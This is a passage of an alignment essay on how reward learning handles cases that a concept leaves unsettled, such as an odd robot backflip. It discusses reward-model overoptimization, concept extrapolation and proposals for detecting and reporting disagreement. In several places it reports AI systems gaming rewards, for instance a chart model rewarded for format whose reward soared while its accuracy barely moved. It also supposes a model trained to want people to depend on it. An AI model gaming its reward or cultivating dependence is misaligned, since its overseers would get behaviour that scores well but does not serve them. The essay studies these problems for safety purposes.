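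The pattern still holds after four years of better models. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score that each reward model could achieve grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If this rule held exactly, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40 per cent. The trend persisted when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

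Other recent experiments use different kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on models that learn from written lists of marking criteria. On a medical task, a separate reference score peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score used for training climbed to 72 per cent. On a science task, the reference score fell 22 points from its peak. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that answered questions about charts was rewarded only for the format of its answers. Its reward rose to 4.7 times its earlier level, while its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its earlier level. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), finds the same problem in methods that train no separate reward model and in methods that only choose between finished answers.

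Each of these experiments had a definite standard that the agent could fall short of. Misreading a chart is clearly an error, and an answer that fails the reference criteria is worse by those criteria. Any experiment that shows a true score falling while another score rises needs a true score for every behaviour, which excludes unsettled cases from the start. To study those cases, researchers would have to show people the agent's strangest behaviour and let them answer that the concept doesn't settle whether it applies.

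#### Eight million comparisons

The most alarming theoretical result depends on the same assumption. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an enormous amount of information about what they want. Random behaviour is safe under these conditions because causing a catastrophe takes skill.

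In the simplest case they consider, each possible outcome is either safe or unsafe. The least information the designers must supply is then

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{s} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-s}\right] \text{ bits}$$

where $s$ is the share of outcomes that are safe, $v$ is how often the agent should end up with a safe one, and $p$ is the chance that any particular outcome is within the agent's reach. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, the agent should be safe nine times in ten, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable. The part in brackets comes to about 8.5 bits, which would be enough to find one safe outcome most of the time. But that outcome will almost certainly be out of reach, so the agent needs a very long list of alternatives, and the total is 8.5 million bits. A choice between two clips supplies about one.

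The figure is so large partly because, in this version, the agent can't infer anything about other outcomes from learning that one is safe. Marklund and colleagues also consider clusters of similar outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the requirement would usually still be enormous. Backflips are clearly an exception, since 900 comparisons were enough to teach one. More importantly for open texture, the proof assumes that every outcome has a true reward, so it shows how an agent could miss an answer that exists but implies nothing about cases where there is no answer.

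### More feedback and less drift

Developers can try to block particular premises of the argument. Christiano and colleagues concluded from the Pong test that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training. Continued feedback addresses the fourth premise, because an evaluator who sees the odd flip while the Hopper is still learning can judge it.

Gao and colleagues estimated how much repeated feedback should help. For reinforcement learning, their formula for the gold score is $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, with its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If training has $k$ rounds, each with fresh labels and a new reward model, and each round covers a distance of $d/k$, the total is

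$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

Repeated feedback therefore adds $\beta d \log k$. Ten rounds add about $2.3\beta d$ and a hundred add twice that, so the benefit keeps growing but each round adds less. This assumes that every round works as well as the first and that the distances add up. The researchers expected it to fail if the rounds became very short, and left testing it to others.

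In an unsettled case, new feedback creates an answer instead of correcting one. Caputo expects precedents to cover most new cases in time, which seems right for a court, where cases arrive at the pace of ordinary life. But an optimizer that loses one way of scoring highly searches for another, as Krcah found when he ruled out the towers and got the falling poles. Marklund and colleagues observe that designers can usually fix a particular failure once they know about it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. The Hopper's evaluators saw only about one per cent of what it did. Continued feedback works well if a person sees the odd behaviour early, before it does any harm.

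Limiting how far the agent may drift from familiar behaviour addresses the third premise instead. Designers can penalise KL divergence in the reward or stop training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the two had much the same effect. The penalty made the gold score stop changing sooner but didn't raise it for a given amount of drift, though they warn that other settings might give a different result. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their model, some intermediate limit can make an agent more useful than one that does nothing, without making it dangerous.

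Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the permitted divergence grow in line with $\log(pM)$, where $p$ is now the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. With $M = 900$ comparisons and a single task, so that $p$ is 1, $\log(pM)$ is 6.8. Picking the best of $n$ candidates produces a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so 6.8, taken as the limit, would allow picking the best of about 2,400. But in the example where 1 per cent of behaviours are unjudged, the best of 2,400 is unjudged more than nine times in ten. The two calculations make different assumptions about how the reward model treats unfamiliar behaviour, and the recommendation concerns how the limit should grow more than its exact value, but a limit that suits the amount of data may not keep an agent among the cases people have judged.

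A strict limit on how far training can move an agent from its starting behaviour also requires that behaviour to be good. A language model can already write sensible answers before preference training, so it loses little by staying close to them. The Hopper began by flailing on the floor, and it would never have learned to flip if it had stayed close to those first movements.

A different challenge to the second premise is that a reward model may already have learned people's concepts. If so, it will apply them correctly to many cases that nobody judged, and most of the plain violations should disappear. But it can't apply them correctly to an unsettled case. At best it could be uncertain where people are uncertain, and a single score can't represent that uncertainty.

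### Nothing to diverge from

All these remedies assume that an agent can be wrong about an unsettled case. But if the case has no right answer, the agent has nothing to diverge from. If nothing determines whether the odd flip counts as a backflip, a Hopper doesn't misapply the concept, whether it performs the flip or avoids it.

Suppose someone asks an usher to seat all the smidgets in the front row. Soames's invented word has no rule for people of Charlie's height, so the usher can seat Charlie in the front row or at the back without disobeying.

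The difficulty is clearer in the case of the two teams of evaluators with identical reward models. The gymnasts' concept rules out the odd flip, so their Hopper makes a mistake if it does one, but the problem is underdetermination, not open texture. The other team's concept leaves open whether the flip counts, so their Hopper makes no mistake. It seems that error and open texture never occur together.

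If there is no right answer about whether a concept covers some behaviour, an agent can't get the answer wrong, so the lack of an answer doesn't make divergence worse. Results like those of Gao and colleagues or Marklund and colleagues show agents doing badly by a true standard, and they are no stronger as evidence where there is no such standard.

A better reply is that people care about more than whether a word applies. If the Hopper were a real machine with its electronics in its torso, its owners would be upset to find that it had spent the night landing on its electronics, whatever they thought "backflip" meant. The word "mother" is a more serious example. If a hospital computer automatically recorded one of the two women involved in an egg donation as the mother, that would not be a misuse of the old word, but both women could still care a great deal about the record.

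The objector can agree with all of this and answer that it changes the subject. The owners have a definite wish that the robot not damage itself, and the robot is acting against it. This is the same kind of failure as the endless rally in Pong, and it seems to have nothing to do with the gap in the concept of a backflip.

The gap still helps to explain why the owners' wish never reached the robot. The team asked its evaluators which clip was closer to a backflip. As long as the Hopper did ordinary flips, the answers were also a good guide to what the owners wanted, since ordinary flips did no damage. When the odd flip comes up, an honest evaluator has no answer and may press "tie". If asked whether she minds the robot landing on its electronics, she would say yes at once. Asking which movement people would rather see could bring out that preference, but it would also bring in preferences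 unrelated to backflips.

#### When the wish runs out as well

People's wishes may sometimes be as unsettled as their words. Slate Star Codex's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) starts from surveys of happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people report how meaningful their lives are. All three measures would rank a millionaire with a loving family above a prisoner in chronic pain. Children learn the word "happiness" from easy comparisons like this, which fit several rules at once, as the judged clips fitted both rotation and height. The essay's author would hate to decide which rule is more objectively correct.

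The essay makes the same claim about morality. Most moral systems agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. Taken to extremes, one implies that we should fill the universe with drugged rats, and another that everyone should sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. The author finds both repugnant. He attributes this to his moral sense that he should follow all these systems together, which is possible in ordinary life but not at the extremes, where following one means abandoning the others.

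There may be no answer about which extreme is better, but people can still have a clear view that either would be worse than what they have now, even if they have no settled view about what should happen instead. An agent that carries one of the systems to its limit goes wrong by leaving the range of outcomes that people can accept, not by misjudging which extreme is better.

The essay *Goodhart* suggests a way to talk about divergence without a single true answer. It holds that several accounts of what a person wants can fit the same facts, and that all of them can be acceptable. One could then count an agent as diverging if its action $a$ is worse than some ordinary alternative $b$ on every acceptable account:

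$$v(a) < v(b) \quad \text{for every acceptable account } v$$

Damaging the robot for no benefit would easily fail this test. The drugged rats might pass because one account ranks them first, even though most people would be horrified. A stricter rule would forbid anything that at least one acceptable account ranks as terrible. That rule excludes the rats, but it also gives a veto to anyone who gets an account onto the list. People would have to choose between these rules, because the meaning of "diverge" doesn't determine which is right.

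#### Two names for a baby

In other cases, people would be content with either answer. Suppose two parents can't choose between naming their baby Anna or Clara. They would be happy with either name, and neither is the right one. If the hospital's computer registers the baby as Anna before they decide, it hasn't missed a right answer, but many parents would still be furious because the decision was theirs.

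An objector can correctly point out that the computer did go against something definite, the parents' wish to choose. This limits the argument, because open texture alone doesn't put an agent in the wrong. The conclusion has to rest on the fifth premise, and people must mind either what the agent does or having no say in it. Hardly anyone would mind about a simulated robot's flips, but almost everyone involved would mind about who counts as a child's mother.

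An agent's choice can also affect which answer people later accept. The druid Edwin kept whichever classification of the aeroplane he formed first, and thought he had discovered it. If a Hopper does the odd flip thousands of times in videos labelled "backflip", people who watch them may come to think that backflips obviously include it. The agent would then have helped to shape the meaning people use to judge whether it diverged from what they wanted. The team could prevent this by making the robot stop and ask before it repeats a doubtful flip, but it would need a way to tell which flips people would find doubtful.

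## Whether an AI system can extend a concept as people would

A robot that stops before a doubtful flip has to predict which flips people would doubt, so it needs some understanding of how people apply a familiar word to a new case. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls this skill concept extrapolation and has argued for years that safe AI depends on it.

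### When features come apart

Armstrong starts by observing that most concepts combine features that usually occur together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short introduction he co-wrote, uses the example of death. People could once define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart went with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Then surgeons learned to transplant hearts, and people whose hearts had stopped were up again the next day. A police robot using the old definition would arrest the surgeons for causing their patients' deaths.

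Franklin and colleagues use the term "model splintering" for what happens when the features behind a concept stop occurring together and its label fits less well. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept past that point while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Doctors did this when they adopted brain death as the general definition of death, and they would have to do it again if they ever learned to rebuild brains. Franklin and colleagues exempt only mathematical concepts from splintering, much as Waismann exempted mathematics from open texture.

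Different surveys of happiness already give different results, and other signs of happiness could diverge too. *Reward splintering for AI design* points out that genuine smiles and certain brain chemicals go with happiness today, but that someone could design a situation in which they don't.

Sometimes a concept splinters and it is still clear how to extend it. Armstrong says in AXRP's 2022 interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* that a car painted a new colour is still a car. But the old idea of temperature has two successors, the quantity that physicists define and the feeling of being hot or cold. Armstrong warns that physics is a misleading guide here, since its concepts usually have one clear successor. If "backflip" has two equally good successors, and a flip counts as a backflip under only one of them, that flip is an unsettled case.

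To illustrate Armstrong's proposal for AI systems, suppose that every smiling face in the training set has "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has "sad". A system rewarded for happy pictures could be responding to the faces or to the writing. Once it can change the writing, it can put "happy" on an unsmiling face and perhaps collect the reward. Armstrong wants the system to notice that the two features have separated and to generate several candidate rewards that each fit the original labels.

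There are always too many candidates to list. In another of his examples, one set of images shows a handwritten zero above another zero, and a second set shows a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve and stroke is also a feature that separates the sets perfectly. Unlabelled new images show which features are worth distinguishing. If some of them have a zero above a one, classifying them depends on whether the top or the bottom digit counts.

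The same goes for the 99 per cent of the Hopper's movements that nobody judged. The occasional flip among them shows that the Hopper can make a full turn without doing it in a single flight. That suggests two candidates, one requiring a single flight and the other accepting any full turn from foot to foot.

### What the world does not correct

By August 2026 Armstrong was looking for funding for a research programme, or possibly a company, to build systems that extend human values to new situations. He distinguishes three approaches. In naive generalisation, a system keeps applying its concepts exactly as training left them. In guided generalisation, the system relies on people to watch and correct it. In explicit generalisation, the system can work out for itself how to extend a concept, and human help is useful but not essential.

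A reward model generalises naively if it scores the odd flip without detecting anything unusual. Evaluators who keep giving feedback are guiding its generalisation. A system that generalises explicitly would detect the landing on the torso, identify it as something that might matter to people, and then work out what to do. Armstrong doubts that bigger models and more patches will reliably produce such a system.

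His main reason is that values have no ground truth to test them against. A system that only has to predict the world can drop a concept that stops being useful, as scientists dropped the vital force that supposedly animated living things. A system with the goal of preventing suffering can't drop the concept of suffering, even if it finds a better way to describe the world in terms of atoms. It also can't check by experiment whether it has extended the concept correctly.

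In 2026, other alignment researchers made a related argument about how errors get corrected. Suppose training leaves a model with the false expectation that answers to problems with logarithms start with the digit 2. When the model designs a bridge, its calculations will conflict with each other or the simulated bridge will fail. It then has a reason to look for the mistake, whatever its goals are. Now suppose training leaves the model with a desire to make people depend on it. If the model notices this desire, it can judge the desire only by the values it already has, and keeping the desire won't cause a similar failure.

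Human evolution gives some support to this. Adrenaline helped our ancestors escape from tigers, but people whose hearts race in a maths exam try to calm down because the adrenaline stops them from doing well. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but people who use contraception rarely see the mismatch as a fault in themselves.

The argument is more convincing about goals than about concepts. What people would say about the odd flip is a fact, and a system that predicts it wrongly can find out by asking them. Asking can correct a mistaken belief about how people use "backflip", but it gives the system no reason to act on their usage. Armstrong similarly distinguishes an AI that knows which course people would think best from one that takes it. When a case is unsettled, asking can show only that the system mispredicted what people would say, not that it misclassified the flip.

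### A small pale fellow

According to an old story, Plato defined a human being as a featherless biped, and Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong gave a disguised version to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's language models. In it, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. One listener grabs one of his "fellows" by the neck and argues that the fellow isn't a real human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener replies that the fellow fits the description and that it would be wrong to exclude him.

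Claude sided with the second listener. It recognised the resemblance to Diogenes and suggested that the first listener should have looked for a plucked bird instead, but didn't consider that he might already be holding one. Armstrong sees this as a sign that language models can reason well about a description without checking whether it leaves out the most important thing.

One prompt shows very little. Armstrong concedes that the wording was misleading, and he reports no answers from people. Many readers would probably also assume that a listener's "fellow" is a person. The prompt also doesn't test how Claude extends the concept of a human, since a chicken definitely isn't one. Claude was missing a fact, as an evaluator is when the clip stops while the Hopper is upside down.

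Armstrong makes a much broader claim, that language models lack the human ability to cope with new situations and are still roughly where they were in 2022. That is hard to reconcile with what they have achieved since. But he says his programme doesn't depend on this claim, because if models are acquiring the ability, making them apply it to human values is more urgent.

### What human writing may have taught

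The case against Armstrong is strongest for models that have learned from human writing. A language model's training data include arguments among judges about vehicles, among gymnastics fans about new elements, and among families about who counts as a mother. To predict how such an argument continues, a model has to learn which similarities people mention, which ones persuade them, and when they decide the old word no longer applies. It may therefore have learned how people extend concepts as well as the concepts themselves, even though nobody designed a mechanism for it.

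Such a model might even predict the public's verdict better than an evaluator could, because it has learned from the disagreements of millions of people. An evaluator tends to assume that others share her reaction, as the people who compared finches with whales and penguins did.

Some of the evidence concerns familiar concepts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) extracts concept representations from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and uses them to predict human judgements. These include judgements of how similar two words are, choices of the odd one out among three pictured things, and context-dependent ratings for 52 pairings of a category with a feature. The representations matched the structure of human categories more clearly than older numerical representations of words did.

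*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) comes closer to testing unusual category members by comparing models with Eleanor Rosch's data from the 1970s. One dataset contains typicality ratings for 552 items in ten categories, with an orange as a typical fruit and a squash as a less typical one. But these items are familiar, and models may have seen the ratings in training, since they were published half a century ago. People can also agree that something is a fruit even if it is an unusual one. The new rule-breaking stories by Nunes and colleagues are a better test of novelty, and some models did well on them.

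#### Thirteen models and three readers

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that language models waver over the same cases as people. There would be no particular reason to expect this if the models had learned only the clear core of each concept. The researchers took one classification task from each of 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text contained negative campaigning, and drew 100 texts for each task. Thirteen language models and the three researchers classified all the texts using the same written instructions.

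The authors measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In the seven tasks where they agreed with each other most, they averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven tasks, the authors averaged only 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Most of the models therefore agreed with the authors about as well as the authors agreed with each other.

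The more interesting result concerns individual texts. If a share $p$ of the models answers yes, their disagreement is

$$2p(1-p)$$

which is 0 when they all agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the more reliable tasks, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the three authors were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they split. In the less reliable tasks, the figures were 0.085 and 0.239. The researchers also recruited 165 online workers, who disagreed more over the texts that had divided the models.

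When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task to include explicit guidance on mixed cases, agreement among the authors rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more closely with the authors, though two of the weaker ones did worse with the longer instructions.

This is good evidence that models can detect where a concept becomes difficult to apply. It is weaker evidence about open texture, because ordinary political texts are seldom cases that nobody could have foreseen. Everyone also had to answer yes or no, so a reader who thought the instructions didn't determine the answer for a text had no way to say so.

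#### Paint through the floor

In an earlier study, *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) used 138 imaginary insurance claims based on real contracts. More than 1,300 people had already judged whether the policies covered the claims, answering yes, no or "can't decide", with about 30 verdicts on each claim. In one claim, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, and the bath cracks and the paint leaks through the floor. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17 per cent of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured paying her.

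GPT-4 nevertheless did best of the 15 models. How strongly it leaned towards "covered" accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in how many people gave that answer. With a cut-off the researchers chose using the human answers, it predicted the majority verdict 83 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "covered".

The models' answers also depended on how the question was worded. Purushothama and colleagues asked each model about each claim in nine ways. For all but nine of the 2,070 pairs of model and claim, the model gave both possible answers at least once. Some of the questions were confusing because they asked whether the model disagreed with a negative statement. GPT-4 was the most consistent, giving the same answer to at least seven of the nine versions for 125 of the 138 claims.

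I put more weight on the study's design than on its scores, because most of the models were small and even GPT-4 is now old. The human data come close to what a study of unsettled cases needs. But the models had to choose between "covered" and "not covered", so the study couldn't show whether they would recognise a claim that people found undecidable.

### Noticing a doubtful flip

Even a system that predicts people well has to recognise when it needs to make a prediction. Novelty alone is a poor signal, because every situation is new in some respect. Daniel Filan, the host of the AXRP interview, points out that the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, keeps reaching new lengths. Any concept could in principle change its application at the next length, as "grue" does at its date. Armstrong replies that a system should ignore such possibilities unless something relevant has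 changed.

A Hopper that stopped at every novelty would stop for the flip with a stiff leg, but also for irrelevant differences such as the day of the week. It would do better to stop when two reasonable interpretations of the concept both fit past verdicts but classify a movement differently. One way to look for such cases is to train a group of reward models, called an ensemble, and check where their scores differ.

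An ensemble can be unanimous about a flip on which people have no answer. Suppose that three features always occur together in the judged clips: a full turn, a landing on the foot and a single flight. A good flip has all three, a failed one has none, and the good flip must score four points higher. Ten reward models with the same penalty on large weights will each give the three features equal weight, or 1.33 points apiece. The odd flip has two of the features, so every model scores it 2.67 points above a failed flip and gives it a 94 per cent chance of being preferred.

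Training each model on a different selection of clips wouldn't help, because the features occur together in every selection. Without the penalty, models with different starting weights would disagree about the unusual flip, but also about a roll along the floor.

| | People have an answer | People have no answer |
|---|---|---|
| The reward models agree | The stiff-legged flip | The odd flip, if the models share a penalty |
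| The reward models disagree | A roll along the floor, if they start from different weights | The odd flip, if they start from different weights |

The results from the political texts point the same way. On the texts that split the three readers, the models' average disagreement of 0.250 is close to what 13 models produce when two disagree with the other 11. Some of these texts may have split the models evenly, but then others must have divided the readers and hardly divided the models. Nakamura and colleagues therefore call disagreement between models an informative but imperfect proxy for ambiguity. Their models came from six developers, whereas the members of a reward ensemble usually share most of their training data, and often the model they start from, so they are less likely to disagree.

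### Asking, holding back and reporting a split

Once a system has noticed a doubtful movement, it can ask someone. Armstrong separates preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are underdefined. If the Hopper rolls along the floor, asking one evaluator one question will probably be enough. If it does the odd flip, her answer will be a new decision, and the system shouldn't record it as a preference she already had. Like any precedent, the decision will have limited reach. The system would learn more by asking several people and seeing whether they agree.

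The answer also depends on how the question describes the behaviour. Most people would probably say yes if told that "the robot went over backwards and landed on its foot", which is true of the odd flip but leaves out the torso. Most would probably say no if told that "the robot fell on its torso and kicked itself upright", which is also true. Armstrong regards choosing the relevant facts as a large part of the skill he wants to build, and his chicken example illustrates this point well.

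Asking takes time, so a system might instead choose behaviour that does well on every candidate. The Hopper loses little by this if it can do clean flips, which qualify under both candidates. Armstrong suggests combining candidates so that each has diminishing returns, for instance by adding the logarithms of their scores.

Suppose that the Hopper can do 8 clean flips a minute or 24 odd ones, and let $t$ be the share of its time that it spends on clean flips. The strict candidate counts only the clean flips, $8t$. The lenient one counts every flip, $8t + 24(1-t)$, or $24 - 16t$. A system that simply added the two counts would do nothing but odd flips, for a total of 24 instead of 16. Adding logarithms means maximising

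$$\ln(8t) + \ln(24 - 16t)$$

which is highest at $t = 0.75$. The Hopper would then do six clean flips and six odd ones a minute. A still more cautious system could maximise whichever count is lower, and it would do only clean flips.

Even a cautious system needs someone to decide how cautious it should be. Armstrong calls his combination a placeholder for a full method, and accepts that it doesn't really work when one candidate values exactly what another condemns. Sometimes there is also no neutral way to hold back. For example, if a hospital computer leaves the mother's name blank after an egg donation, it still affects both women involved.

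The remaining option is for the model to report that people would disagree. This matters most when people treat a model as an authority on what words mean. Kevin Newsom, a US federal judge, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about an in-ground trampoline. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) observes that such a query assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. It adds that critics have mostly attacked the second assumption. If a model predicts that people would split evenly on whether installing the trampoline counts as landscaping, reporting that split would help a judge more than choosing a side.

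A report of this kind can also include a count. Nakamura and colleagues propose giving a range whenever some cases are ambiguous, where the lower limit counts none of them and the upper limit counts them all. If the Hopper did 1,000 movements overnight, of which 700 were clearly backflips and 100 were doubtful, the system should report between 700 and 800 backflips. The team could narrow the range by deciding whether the doubtful movements are backflips, but not by counting more carefully.

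### A fair test

None of these studies shows whether a system can recognise an unsettled case, but a team could test this by comparing the system's judgements of strange movements with those of a panel of people. The movements should be new, so that no model could have learned people's verdicts on them. An optimizer is a good source because it produces flips that nobody would think of. The test also needs strange but clear cases, such as the stiff-legged flip, because otherwise a system could do well by calling every case unsettled.

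Each member of the panel would see the whole movement, with a list of what touched the floor, and choose one of four answers:

- It is a backflip.
- It is not a backflip.
- I would need to know more about what happened.
- I know what happened, and the word doesn't settle it.

The last two answers separate missing facts from a gap in the concept, whereas the original training used "can't tell" for both. The panel should be large, because the typical sampling error in a share near one half is about 9 percentage points with 30 people and 2.5 with 400. The order of the movements should vary between people, since the flips someone has just watched can shift their standards.

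The system would then predict what share of the panel gave each answer. A simple penalty is

$$\sum_k (q_k - p_k)^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of people who gave answer $k$ and $q_k$ is the share that the system predicted. The penalty is zero only if the whole prediction is right. Suppose that nobody needs more information. For the stiff-legged flip, 97 per cent of people say yes, 2 per cent say no and 1 per cent say the word doesn't settle it. For the odd flip, the figures are 40, 35 and 25 per cent.

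| What the system predicts | Penalty for the stiff-legged flip | Penalty for the odd flip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone says yes to both flips | 0.001 | 0.545 | 0.546 |
| A third of people give each answer, for both flips | 0.608 | 0.012 | 0.620 |
| 95, 5 and 0 per cent for the first flip; 50, 40 and 10 for the second | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.036 |

A test that compared the systems only with the most common answer would have given the first system a perfect score, because that answer was yes in both cases. Scoring against the full spread of people's answers shows that the first system was overconfident about the odd flip, and also penalises the second system for being unsure about an easy one.

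The scores would still need a human benchmark. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) faces a similar problem, because people disagree so much about common sense that hardly any answer can count as correct. It treats each of 35 models as one more respondent alongside 2,046 people. The best model was rated at least as commonsensical as 64.5 per cent of the people, and more than two-thirds of the models fell below the human median. Members of the backflip panel could likewise predict the rest of the panel's answers, and the team could count how many members the system predicted better than.

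The team also needs to check whether wording affects the system's predictions more than people's answers, which it could do by describing each movement in several equally accurate ways. A system that changed its prediction whenever someone reversed the order of the options would be of little use to an evaluator, even if its predictions were accurate on average.

A system could pass all of these tests and still keep doing odd flips, because predicting that people will disagree about them doesn't make it stop. To test whether it would stop, the team would have to let the system control a Hopper, give it a way to ask questions, and count how many odd flips it did before asking one.
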